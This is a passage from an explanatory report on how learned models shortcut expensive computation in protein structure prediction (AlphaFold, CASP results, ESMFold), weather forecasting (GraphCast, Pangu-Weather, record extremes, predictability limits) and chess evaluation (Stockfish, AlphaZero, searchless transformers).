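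The Evoformer also makes the entries in the pair table consistent with one another by updating each entry from those that share a residue with it. If residue 12 lies within 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of residue 47, and 47 lies within 8 ångströms of residue 80, then 12 and 80 can't be more than 16 ångströms apart. The network's design makes such relations among three residues easy to learn, though nobody programs this rule into it. For a chain of 100 residues, the network refines 4,950 pairs rather than listing the 5 × 10^47 possible shapes.

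A second component converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves them into place over eight rounds. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain. The system then feeds its result back through the whole network several times. Along with the coordinates, it gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100.

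AlphaFold 2 spreads a one-time training cost over many predictions. Training cost about $80,000 in 2026 prices, by couteiral's estimate. The trained model predicts a structure in minutes to hours, and DeepMind's public database now holds nearly 215 million predictions. The estimate excludes the largest cost, which was the decades of laboratory work behind the roughly 140,000 structures available for training.

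### Blind tests from 2018 to 2026

Most of the evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. The usual score, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, so a perfect prediction scores 100.

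DeepMind's first AlphaFold clearly won the CASP competition in 2018 by predicting distances between residues from alignments. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 greatly outperformed every other method and rivalled laboratory accuracy in most cases. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best prediction for each single chain had a median score above 90 that year. couteiral adds that two laboratories learned from AlphaFold's predictions that they had misread their own data. AlphaFold 2 was therefore a shortcut by a demanding standard, because it was tested against strong competitors on proteins whose structures had not been published.

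Predictions of complexes, in which several chains bind to one another, made a similar leap at CASP15 in 2022. CASP16, two years later, brought much less change. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no further improvement for single chains, and they attribute this mainly to most predictions already agreeing with experiment about as closely as measurement error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the predictors collectively got every overall fold right. Large proteins remained difficult. Even the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 proteins or parts of proteins, and 18 of these came from proteins of at least 500 residues.

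Complexes had more room for improvement. The typical best prediction scored about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains, and the organisers think the experimental limit is probably higher. Announcing the next round, CASP (2026) wrote that the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau". For single chains the plateau mostly reflects success, but elsewhere it reflects unsolved problems, so CASP17 concentrated on antibodies, nucleic acids, drug-like molecules, flexible proteins and proteins with few known relatives.

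The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. A Xinhua news report by Mao and Yang (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, credits a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin with first place in several categories, including single chains, complexes and immune complexes. The team's system gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their outputs. The report gives ranks but no accuracy scores, so we can't tell from it whether anyone did better than in 2024.

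### Where the record is thin

If AlphaFold depends on correlated mutations, it should do worse where evolution has left few of them. Antibodies are a good test because an immune system builds them within one animal's lifetime, by shuffling gene segments and then mutating the result. An antibody and its target therefore have no long shared history in which each adapted to keep the fit. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 per cent of complexes were very difficult, especially those of antibodies with their targets, and that each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right.

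One group did better by generating many candidate arrangements, partly with a conventional physics-based docking program, and refining them with versions of AlphaFold. Its results were still poor for three of the eight antibody and nanobody targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that the docking program's contribution is unclear. But the partial success suggests that AlphaFold can often identify a good arrangement that it would not have found on its own.

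RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit, is a more ambiguous case. Almost all RNA predictions in CASP16 were poor when no related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Yet RNA sequences contain correlated mutations, because the units that pair to form double helices must match. Predictors recovered most of these standard pairs but failed on the irregular ones. For one RNA molecule, even the closest prediction contained none of the six irregular pairs seen in the laboratory.

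Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is the small number of known RNA structures. The public archive added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, while its total for all molecules is now roughly 240,000. If they are right, a network needs both an alignment and enough solved structures to learn how patterns in alignments correspond to shapes, and RNA has too few solved structures.

Proteins with more than one shape pose a different difficulty, because an alignment mixes the constraints from every shape that matters to the organism without showing which contacts belong together. Ten CASP16 targets had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but all five had partial templates, and only one included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape. In another test, none of 35 submissions reproduced both kinds of measurement on a short flexible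 linker between two parts of a protein. Evolution also leaves no record of the order in which a chain folds, so couteiral argues that AlphaFold solved structure prediction but not the folding problem.

CASP16 provides little evidence from the most direct test, proteins with few known relatives. The number of related sequences had only a minor effect on accuracy, but few targets had small alignments. Other evidence suggests that the effect can be large. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, note that accuracy drops considerably without co-evolutionary data. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a protein with a novel fold that evolved only in a computer simulation. The confidence score from AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor of AlphaFold 2, was 41.6 with the sequence alone and 95.9 with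 an added alignment of relatives from the simulation. These are confidence scores for a protein that nobody has made, so they do not show that the second prediction was correct.

### Coding agents with and without databases

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 general-purpose coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could predict the structures of CASP16 proteins with and without databases of sequences and structures. The agents had to write and run their own programs within a fixed time, and could not use other neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. A score in the low twenties usually means that the overall shape is wrong.

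Much of the gain probably came from copying known structures. With access to databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close structural template, but got less than half its score when a search found no template. The experiment removed sequences and structures together, so it doesn't measure how much the agents gained from correlated mutations alone. Without a template, the agents lacked a good way to find candidate shapes or to judge them. Zheng and colleagues tested whether conventional energy formulas could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent, and found them barely better than guessing.

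Even the score of 24.1 may depend partly on the record left by evolution. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and archaea and asked them to predict the next residue. Fable 5.2 was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent on shuffled copies of the same proteins. It did better on families with more known members, as models trained only on protein sequences do. The GPT and Gemini models showed almost no such ability. Removing the databases therefore does not remove what a model has already stored in its parameters. The targets date from 2024, so some of the answers may also have been in newer models' training data.

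General-purpose agents are nonetheless improving against older standards. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang (2026) mentions another benchmark on which these agents beat the best automated methods of early CASP rounds under the same conditions, but attributes such results to memory.

### Physics or memory

The same question arises for AlphaFold. A network should be able to predict the structures of proteins unlike any in its training data if it has learned the forces between atoms, but should fail on them if it mainly retrieves and adapts known structures.

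In a cell, a protein's sequence and the laws of physics determine its shape, without an alignment. Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold has learned some of this physics as an approximate energy function, a formula that gives better scores to more stable shapes, and that it uses co-evolution to find the right region of an enormous search space. To test this, they gave AlphaFold candidate structures without any related sequences, and its output ranked good candidates above bad ones.

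Designed proteins support this view, because they have no evolutionary history. According to couteiral, screening designs with AlphaFold raised the success rate of protein design about tenfold. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models can now design proteins too.) For designed antibodies, AlphaFold 3 gave a randomly chosen successful design a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure 86 per cent of the time. However, designers tend to choose simple, regular folds, which makes the search easy. An analysis of design competitions also found that a designed protein's similarity to structures already in the public archive best predicted whether it would bind its target.

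Part of the evidence that structure-prediction models rely on memory comes from inputs that make no physical sense. One experiment used CDK2, a human enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. The experimenters replaced every residue lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest residue, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP in the same place. When the experimenters filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine instead, the models kept ATP inside even though its atoms overlapped with the protein's. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* found the same bias toward the original arrangement across a range of similar changes, though the models sometimes moved the bound molecule part of the way out.

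The altered enzyme still resembles thousands of ordinary relatives with intact pockets, and nearly all similar structures in the training data have ATP or a drug in the pocket. A model that retrieved similar structures would make this error. But the experiment doesn't refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested how AlphaFold ranks shapes of a protein chain. This experiment tests how later models place a second molecule, for which co-evolution offers little guidance. A scoring function learned from natural structures could also be accurate for plausible shapes but badly wrong for absurd ones, which its training data didn't include.

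AlphaFold-like models show a similar weakness in realistic cases. Adding a single methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens) to a candidate anti-inflammatory drug changed its potency 250-fold by twisting the molecule into a better-fitting shape. Conventional physics-based simulation can reproduce the twist, but couteiral reports that AlphaFold-like models do not even predict the change in how the drug sits in its binding pocket. On the evidence so far, AlphaFold has probably learned a useful approximation to protein energetics that holds near the structures it was trained on, and it relies on evolutionary data to get close to the right structure.

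Protein language models also depend on evolutionary data, though they don't need an alignment for each prediction. The original ESMFold, released by Meta in 2022, predicts a structure from a single sequence. Its underlying network was trained to fill in hidden residues in millions of proteins, a task that is easier if the network has learned which positions vary together. Its parameters therefore already contain much of the information that AlphaFold 2 gets from each protein's alignment. This can help when a protein has few close relatives to align. ESMFold gave high confidence scores to the novel folds from the computer simulation that AlphaFold 3 had scored low, but the simulation had used ESMFold to select those proteins.

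ESMFold2 followed in May 2026, built on a language model trained on billions of proteins. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that Biohub, the San Francisco research institute that built it, found it more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on complexes, including antibodies bound to their targets. Better results on antibodies are harder to explain by co-evolution between the partners, so they are some evidence that models can learn more general rules of binding. Biohub also used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, asked how well it handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at unusual structures, particularly those of proteins known only from DNA in soil, seawater and other environments.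 Most of the new predictions are for proteins of this kind.

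## Weather forecasting: predicting large scales without simulating small ones

The laws of motion and heat determine what the atmosphere does next, and computers have calculated this step by step since the 1950s. Weather forecasters therefore don't have to search an enormous number of possibilities, as a protein model does to find a protein's shape. Forecasting is difficult because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nobody knows its present state exactly, and small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast.

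### Why better measurements stop helping

In the simplest kind of chaos, errors of all sizes grow at the same exponential rate, so better measurements can always extend the forecast a little. The butterfly effect, in the strict sense that goes back to a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, limits how far ahead any forecast can reach, because smaller errors grow faster. Suppose errors in weather features 500 km across take two days to spoil features 1,000 km across, errors in 250-km features take one day to spoil the 500-km ones, and the time keeps halving at each smaller scale. An error that begins at the tiniest scale then reaches the 1,000-km features after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … days. That total never exceeds four days, so shrinking the initial error further adds almost no forecast time.

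The usual estimate of this limit for the real atmosphere is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that estimate to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later studies changed it only slightly. One found that cutting current errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In others, detailed simulations that began almost identically took about 17 days to diverge completely in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

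Forecasting from past data alone looked even less promising. The obvious method is to find a past day whose weather matched today's and see what happened next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 estimate that this would take about 10^30 years of records. The number is so large because the whole weather map has to match. If 30 independent features had to agree, and each did so by chance one time in ten, a forecaster would need to search about 10^30 past maps.

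### One short step, repeated

Learned weather models can be trained on about 40 years of records. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and outputs the state six hours from now. At full resolution, a state consists of 227 quantities at each of about a million grid points, or some 236 million numbers. The model then repeats the step with its output as the current state, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, works similarly but uses only one starting state and has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

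Both models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a "reanalysis") that combines observations with a physics-based model. Each pair of states a few hours apart is a training example, and neither forecasting model has the equations of motion programmed in.

The old estimate was so pessimistic partly because it assumed that a forecaster must match the whole globe at once. Weather travels only a limited distance in six hours, so the next state at any place depends mainly on its surroundings, and similar rules apply in many places. A single day of global data therefore contains thousands of partly independent training examples. *HealDA* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. Its network had to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere from observations, a global task for which 20 years of data provide only about 7,300 daily examples. It overfitted badly, much more than networks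 that only step the weather forward.

Once trained, these models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based ones, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). They are also more accurate by most standard measures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start or develop slightly differently, so that their spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. For temperatures over land three days ahead, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts was 25 per cent lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the ensemble, and 17 per cent lower for WeatherGen.

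A simple statistical correction, fitted to the ECMWF ensemble's past errors, reduced the ensemble's error by 14 per cent. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the corrected ensemble is the fairer baseline. WeatherNext 2's error is still about 13 per cent lower than the corrected ensemble's, but WeatherGen's advantage shrinks to 3 or 4 per cent.

The learned models depend on physics-based ones for their starting states as well as their training data. All the forecasts in this comparison started from ECMWF's analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that blends new observations with a physics-based forecast. A few newer models forecast directly from observations. *HealDA* uses a learned model to estimate the starting state, but its estimates still gave worse forecasts than ERA5's. So far, the well-tested shortcut replaces the forward simulation but not the physics-based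 estimate of the starting state.

### Networks that predict the past

To look for the source of this accuracy, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data, one to predict the next state and the other to predict the previous one. They scored each prediction by how well its departures from normal in the pressure pattern about five kilometres up matched the real ones. A perfect match scores 1, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the lower limit of useful skill. On ERA5, the forward network stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and the backward one for 6.5.

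It is surprising that the backward network worked at all, because friction and mixing erase differences that a simulation run in reverse has to recreate. In the simplest case, heat flow, a ripple of temperature along a metal bar fades as e^(−κk²t), where κ is a constant of the metal and k grows as the ripple gets shorter. Suppose a long ripple shrinks to a tenth of its size in an hour. In the same hour, a ripple half as long shrinks by a factor of 10^4, and one a quarter as long by 10^16. In reverse, the ripples grow by these factors, so even a tiny error in the fine detail becomes enormous. When the team ran the equations of simple chaotic systems backward, the results blew up in the same way.

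The learned models also lacked the butterfly effect, an absence Tobias Selz and George Craig first noticed in Pangu-Weather in 2023. In a physics-based model, very small disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, much faster than large ones. In the learned models, disturbances of every size grew at the same modest exponential rate, both forward and backward in time. Networks trained on 40 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified climate model, behaved the same way, so quirks of the ERA5 data can't be the whole cause.

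Chen and colleagues report that newer models designed to produce ensembles also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth, but their evidence is limited. They used a single starting date, and three of their four models began with about as much small-scale spread as the physics ensemble, which left little room for growth. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, started with much less, and its small-scale spread did not grow as expected.

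### A toy atmosphere with the small scales removed

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the good forecasts, the missing butterfly effect and the skilful predictions of the past all result from coarse-grained training data, meaning data that describe only the larger and slower features of the atmosphere. ERA5 comes from a model with grid spacing of about 31 km, too coarse to resolve individual thunderstorms, and sampling it once every 24 hours also leaves out much of what happens in between.

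Nobody has complete data on the real atmosphere, so the team tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates some of its behaviour. Eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, sit in a ring, like weather readings at eight points around a circle of latitude. Each has 32 small, fast variables attached, which play the part of gusts and clouds. The slow variables obey

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of the 32 fast variables attached to Xᵢ).

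The first term passes activity around the ring, the second damps it, the constant 20 drives the system, and the last term is the effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. A similar equation governs the fast variables, which change about ten times as quickly.

The team trained 12 networks of identical design. Half predicted forward and half backward, and half were given only the eight slow variables while the others were given all 264. The interval between states was one, five or ten steps of the program that solves the equations. Networks given only the slow variables at the longest interval behaved like the weather models, with good forecasts, usable predictions of the past and no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at the shortest interval behaved much more like the equations. Their backward predictions blew up and tiny disturbances grew rapidly, but their forecasts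 of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

In the full system, errors in the slow variables grow as fast as errors in the fast ones, because the fast variables drive the slow ones. In the network with the coarsest data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly. Its forecasts should therefore stay accurate about eight times as long, unless the network's own mistakes spoil them first.

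Dropping the small scales would normally make a forecast worse, because they affect the large ones. Thunderstorms, for example, change the wider flow by carrying heat upward. A physics-based model with a coarse grid needs hand-written formulas for such effects, and these formulas are a leading source of its errors. A network can learn the average effect from examples without tracking each storm, which avoids tracking errors that would spread to the larger scales. The shortcut works because the weather has compressible structure, in that its large scales approximately follow a rule of their own that is accurate enough for about ten days.

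The evidence from real weather models is weaker. The team ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own, without retraining. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. With one-hour steps, small disturbances also grew quickly, resembling the butterfly effect. But a ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the 24-hour network and 240 with the hourly one, so small mistakes in each step have many more chances to build up. The hourly network also developed unphysical behaviour near the poles and too much fine detail. Accumulated mistakes could therefore explain much of the drop. The Lorenz 96 experiment is more convincing because it also varied which variables the networks received. Without the fast variables, even the shortest interval did not generally produce butterfly-like growth.

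If coarse-graining helps because it suppresses small errors, models that amplify fine detail should fail on long runs. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight learned models for two simulated years. FourCastNet broke down after about ten days and GraphCast after roughly a year. In both, the errors began at small scales. The most stable models removed noise from their inputs. One of them, Microsoft's Aurora, produced realistic weather even when the team started it from a picture of a cat.

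That weather was plausible, but it wasn't a forecast. It also didn't seem to be replayed from the training data. If it were, each state should lie much closer to one past day than to any other, and the team found no sign of this in Aurora or in SFNO, another stable model. On long runs, however, the date given to the model can override the starting state. When the team gave Aurora the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June, its temperatures moved to a June pattern within days.

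### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model trained on past weather might fail on weather more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind at a land location broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same event at neighbouring grid points. Over all days, GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. In the record-breaking cases, HRES beat both of them and Pangu-Weather at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the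 weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have something like a built-in cap on their forecasts near the most extreme values in their training data.

Wessel and colleagues object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The learned models in that study are trained to minimise average error, usually squared error, and the forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single simulation, which can reach extremes that a mean smooths away.

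The difference can matter even when two forecasts contain identical information. Suppose temperature departures from normal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a simulation varies by the same amount, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The forecast with the smallest squared error is then 0.8 times the simulated departure. Its typical error over all days is 3.0 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the simulation. But on days that turn out 15 °C above normal, the forecast is too low by 5.4 °C on average, and the simulation by 3 °C. Dividing the forecast by 0.8 recovers the simulation, so the forecast's larger error on hot days isn't due to missing information. Both shortfalls also grow in proportion to the departure from normal, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found can arise without a cap.

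This probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted all forecasts up or down to see how each model traded missed records against false alarms. The two forecasts in the example would do equally well on this test, yet HRES beat GraphCast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for the same year. It converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using the relationship between the model's forecasts and the actual weather at each location. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extreme temperature, wind, pressure and rain in most settings, including at record levels. But the study used a much coarser grid, which smooths out local peaks, and fitted the conversion to the same year that it scored.

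Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022 made up to five days ahead. They counted a heat record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Heat records missed | Improvement in forecasting whether a record would occur, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | 39–45% | – |
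| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The simple correction eliminated the difference in missed records, but partly by forecasting too many records. The learned models gave more accurate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had thought models of this type would probably have similar trouble with unprecedented events, but for heat these models don't seem to do worse than the physics ensemble.

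The size of the advantage depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains 795,818 heat records. ERA5 contains 622,799 for the same year, but only 317,268 records appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the learned models lost most of their lead, and in some cases the ECMWF ensemble was better. The learned models were ahead again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. They missed 50 to 52 per cent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble.

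The study covers one variable in one year, so it doesn't show how such ensembles handle record cold, record wind, extreme rain or tropical cyclones. The hardest cases are "gray swans", events that are physically possible but have no precedent in the data. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes an experiment in which neural networks could not forecast events beyond the range of their training data. Yet GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues say this may be because similar events had happened in other regions. Many local heat records may be easy to forecast for the same reason, since a temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Madrid, but a cyclone stronger than any in the data has no such counterpart.

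### Beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast from starting states in ERA5 and adjusted each state little by little until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and statistically better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in a starting state. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least 30 days.

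This is not a forecasting method, because it needs to know the future weather. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, stresses that the tests used only historical data. Chaos also makes the fitting easier, since tiny changes to the starting state can steer the later weather. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, Vonich and Hakim limited the fitting to 14 days because longer periods needed ever finer adjustments. They reached 32 days by using 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, more than any weather instrument can measure.

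A more basic objection is that the adjustments may compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted variables, which explains some of the gap.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then tested the objection by adjusting GraphCast and leaving the starting state alone. Their correction amounted to about half a per cent of GraphCast's parameters and reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. A good fit to the later weather therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was at fault. In another experiment, they accepted a change to the starting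 state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The adjusted states alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. Vonich and Hakim now describe their earlier reading of the 30-day result as uncertain, and they can't say where real improvement ends and overfitting begins.

For forecasts weeks ahead, researchers have mostly taken coarse-graining further. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trains a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. The model roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) replaces hundreds of short steps with a single long one. Forty years of records contain few independent examples of such long steps, so the paper uses an existing learned model to generate more than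 10,000 years of artificial weather for training. The resulting model was about as skilful as ECMWF's system at forecasting weeks to months ahead, and it improved with more artificial weather.

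## Game evaluation: replacing deep search with a learned judgment

In chess and Go, unlike in weather forecasting, the starting state and the effect of each move are known exactly. The difficulty is the number of ways a game can continue. In the early 1980s, computer scientists proved that chess and Go, extended to boards of any size, are EXPTIME-complete (for Go, under the Japanese rule on repetition), so any method of perfect play needs exponential time on some positions.

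These theorems describe what happens as the board grows, so they don't apply to the 8-by-8 chessboard. Chess on that board is hard because it has around 10^44 legal positions. A computer that worked out the result of a trillion positions a second would need more than 10^24 years to get through them. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements.

### What an evaluation function replaces

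A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each player, means considering 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, lines of play. Alpha-beta search, the classical method, skips lines that can't affect the choice. Once one reply refutes a move, for example, the program ignores the other replies. In the best case this cuts the work to about 50 million lines, but most games last far longer than ten moves.

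An evaluation function scores a position without playing it out, so the search can stop early. The simplest ones count material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn. This crude rule works fairly well because material gained partway through a chess game helps predict the result. The side with an extra rook usually wins, wherever the other pieces stand.

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, still uses alpha-beta search, but a small neural network now scores the positions. The network's first layer adds up contributions from the pieces on their squares. Most moves change only a few of these, so the program subtracts the old contributions and adds the new ones instead of recomputing the whole sum, and each evaluation takes very little computation. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) cites rating lists from August 2021 that put Stockfish 14, which has such a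 network, at 3555 and Stockfish 8, which has none, at 3375. The network accounts for only part of the gap, since the search also improved between versions.

### How AlphaZero trains its own judgment

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, together called the policy, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result.

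The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations in repeated simulations. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + cP√N/(1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that chose this move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few trials. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with P = 0.5 and 50 trials gets a bonus of about 0.1, and so does an untried move with P = 0.01. The search may therefore take a long time to try a good move if the network gives it a very low probability.

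After the simulations, the program plays one of the moves it tried most often. It plays many games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy matches how often the search tried each move and its value matches the result of the game. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which usually produce better targets. This is amortisation, because the network learns to immediately give an answer that previously took hundreds of simulations.

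Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, uses a much larger network than Stockfish and examines far fewer positions. Both play at a superhuman level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes a rating list of 19 April 2026 on which Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444.

### How much search the network absorbs

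An engine's rating doesn't show how much of its strength comes from the network and how much from the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, separated the two. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion scores and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. In play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

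The team held a tournament between this transformer and several engines. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 per cent against them.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | – | 2711 |

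For AlphaZero and Leela, the first column shows results when the value network alone compares the legal moves, and the second shows results with 400 simulations added per move. Search added about 450 points to each program. Leela's network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can replace roughly 400 simulations per move. This comparison is rough because the programs differ in size and training.

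In fast games on Lichess, the transformer's rating was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign hopeless positions while programs play on, that the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

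The transformer also had a little help from Stockfish in won positions. Its input is the current board without the earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans without completing one. When its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them.

The searchless transformer fails this report's test for shortcuts because it is weaker than Stockfish and, as Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge, too slow for computer tournaments. Evaluation networks combined with search pass the test, and the strongest engines all use them.

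Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a better searchless player of about the same size as the earlier transformer. Their network can learn which pairs of squares matter to each other, which suits chess because a bishop affects distant squares on its diagonal but not the square directly in front of it. The network reached a rating of 2347 by evaluating each position only once, a modest gain over the earlier transformer's 2299, and used about 30 times less computation. Evaluating the result of every legal move raised its rating to 2385.

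### Boards unlike the training data

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far such learning extends. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best move, after removing from the training data every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Their network had a Lichess rating of about 1550 in very fast games, which made it much weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built.

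On boards with extra pieces, 97 per cent of the network's moves were legal, but only 30 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56 per cent on ordinary boards. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal and 2 per cent matched Stockfish's. The network had apparently learned in a general way how the pieces move, but its ability to choose good moves depended much more on familiar positions.

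Results were similar in full games. Against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Against humans on Lichess, its rating was about the same in both forms of chess. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because humans also rely on patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

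### Compression without exactness

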